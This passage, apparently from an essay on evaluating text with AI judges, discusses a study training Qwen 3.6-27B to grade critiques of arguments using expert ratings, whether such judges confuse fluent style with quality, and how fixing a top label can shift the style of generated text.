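These remedies would be less necessary if quality scores did not depend on style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* is somewhat encouraging on this point. The researchers used ratings from human experts to train Qwen 3.6-27B to grade critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI strategy.

Before training, the model often overrated bad critiques, especially those written by other models. On one test set, it gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques that an expert considered almost worthless, and to 10 per cent of the equally bad human-written ones. After training, it gave none of these critiques such a high score. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. Another possible reason is that the collection's builders used judge models to help select the model-written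 critiques, so the bad ones were the kind that such judges tend to overrate.

The researchers tested the judge on rewritten critiques to see whether it had only learned to recognise a style, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed, with the judge doing worse than the untrained model in two of the five train-test splits. Training longer on one split reduced the judge's error on translations from 0.084 to 0.055, so the weak results may have come partly from stopping too early.

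The researchers warn that superficial cues could remain after a paraphrase, and their own results lend this some support. The untrained model also gave rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, yet it was the one that overrated bad critiques by other models. Stable ratings under rewriting therefore don't show that a judge ignores style. A more informative test would be to rewrite each critique in deliberately different styles, such as confident and hesitant, and check whether the ratings change.

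Other judges do seem to confuse quality with style. Cui and colleagues suspect theirs did when it gave conventional code high grades. The judge of conceptual reasoning had the advantage of learning from experts in the same field.

For some kinds of writing, quality and style can't be clearly separated. *Creative Priming* (2026) includes a rubric that separates instructions about what to think from instructions about presentation, such as putting the answer in a folktale. The rubric has an exception for requests like "write a poem", where guidance on style counts as guidance on content. A quality score that ignored style would leave out much of what makes a poem good.

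Using a judge with no style preference would remove only part of the shift. If ornate text gets the top label four times as often as other text because its writers check their facts, a fair judge would preserve that difference, and forcing the top label would still raise ornate text from 20 to 50 per cent of the output. To prevent this, the developer has to score text within each style, or the user has to fix the style as well as the label.
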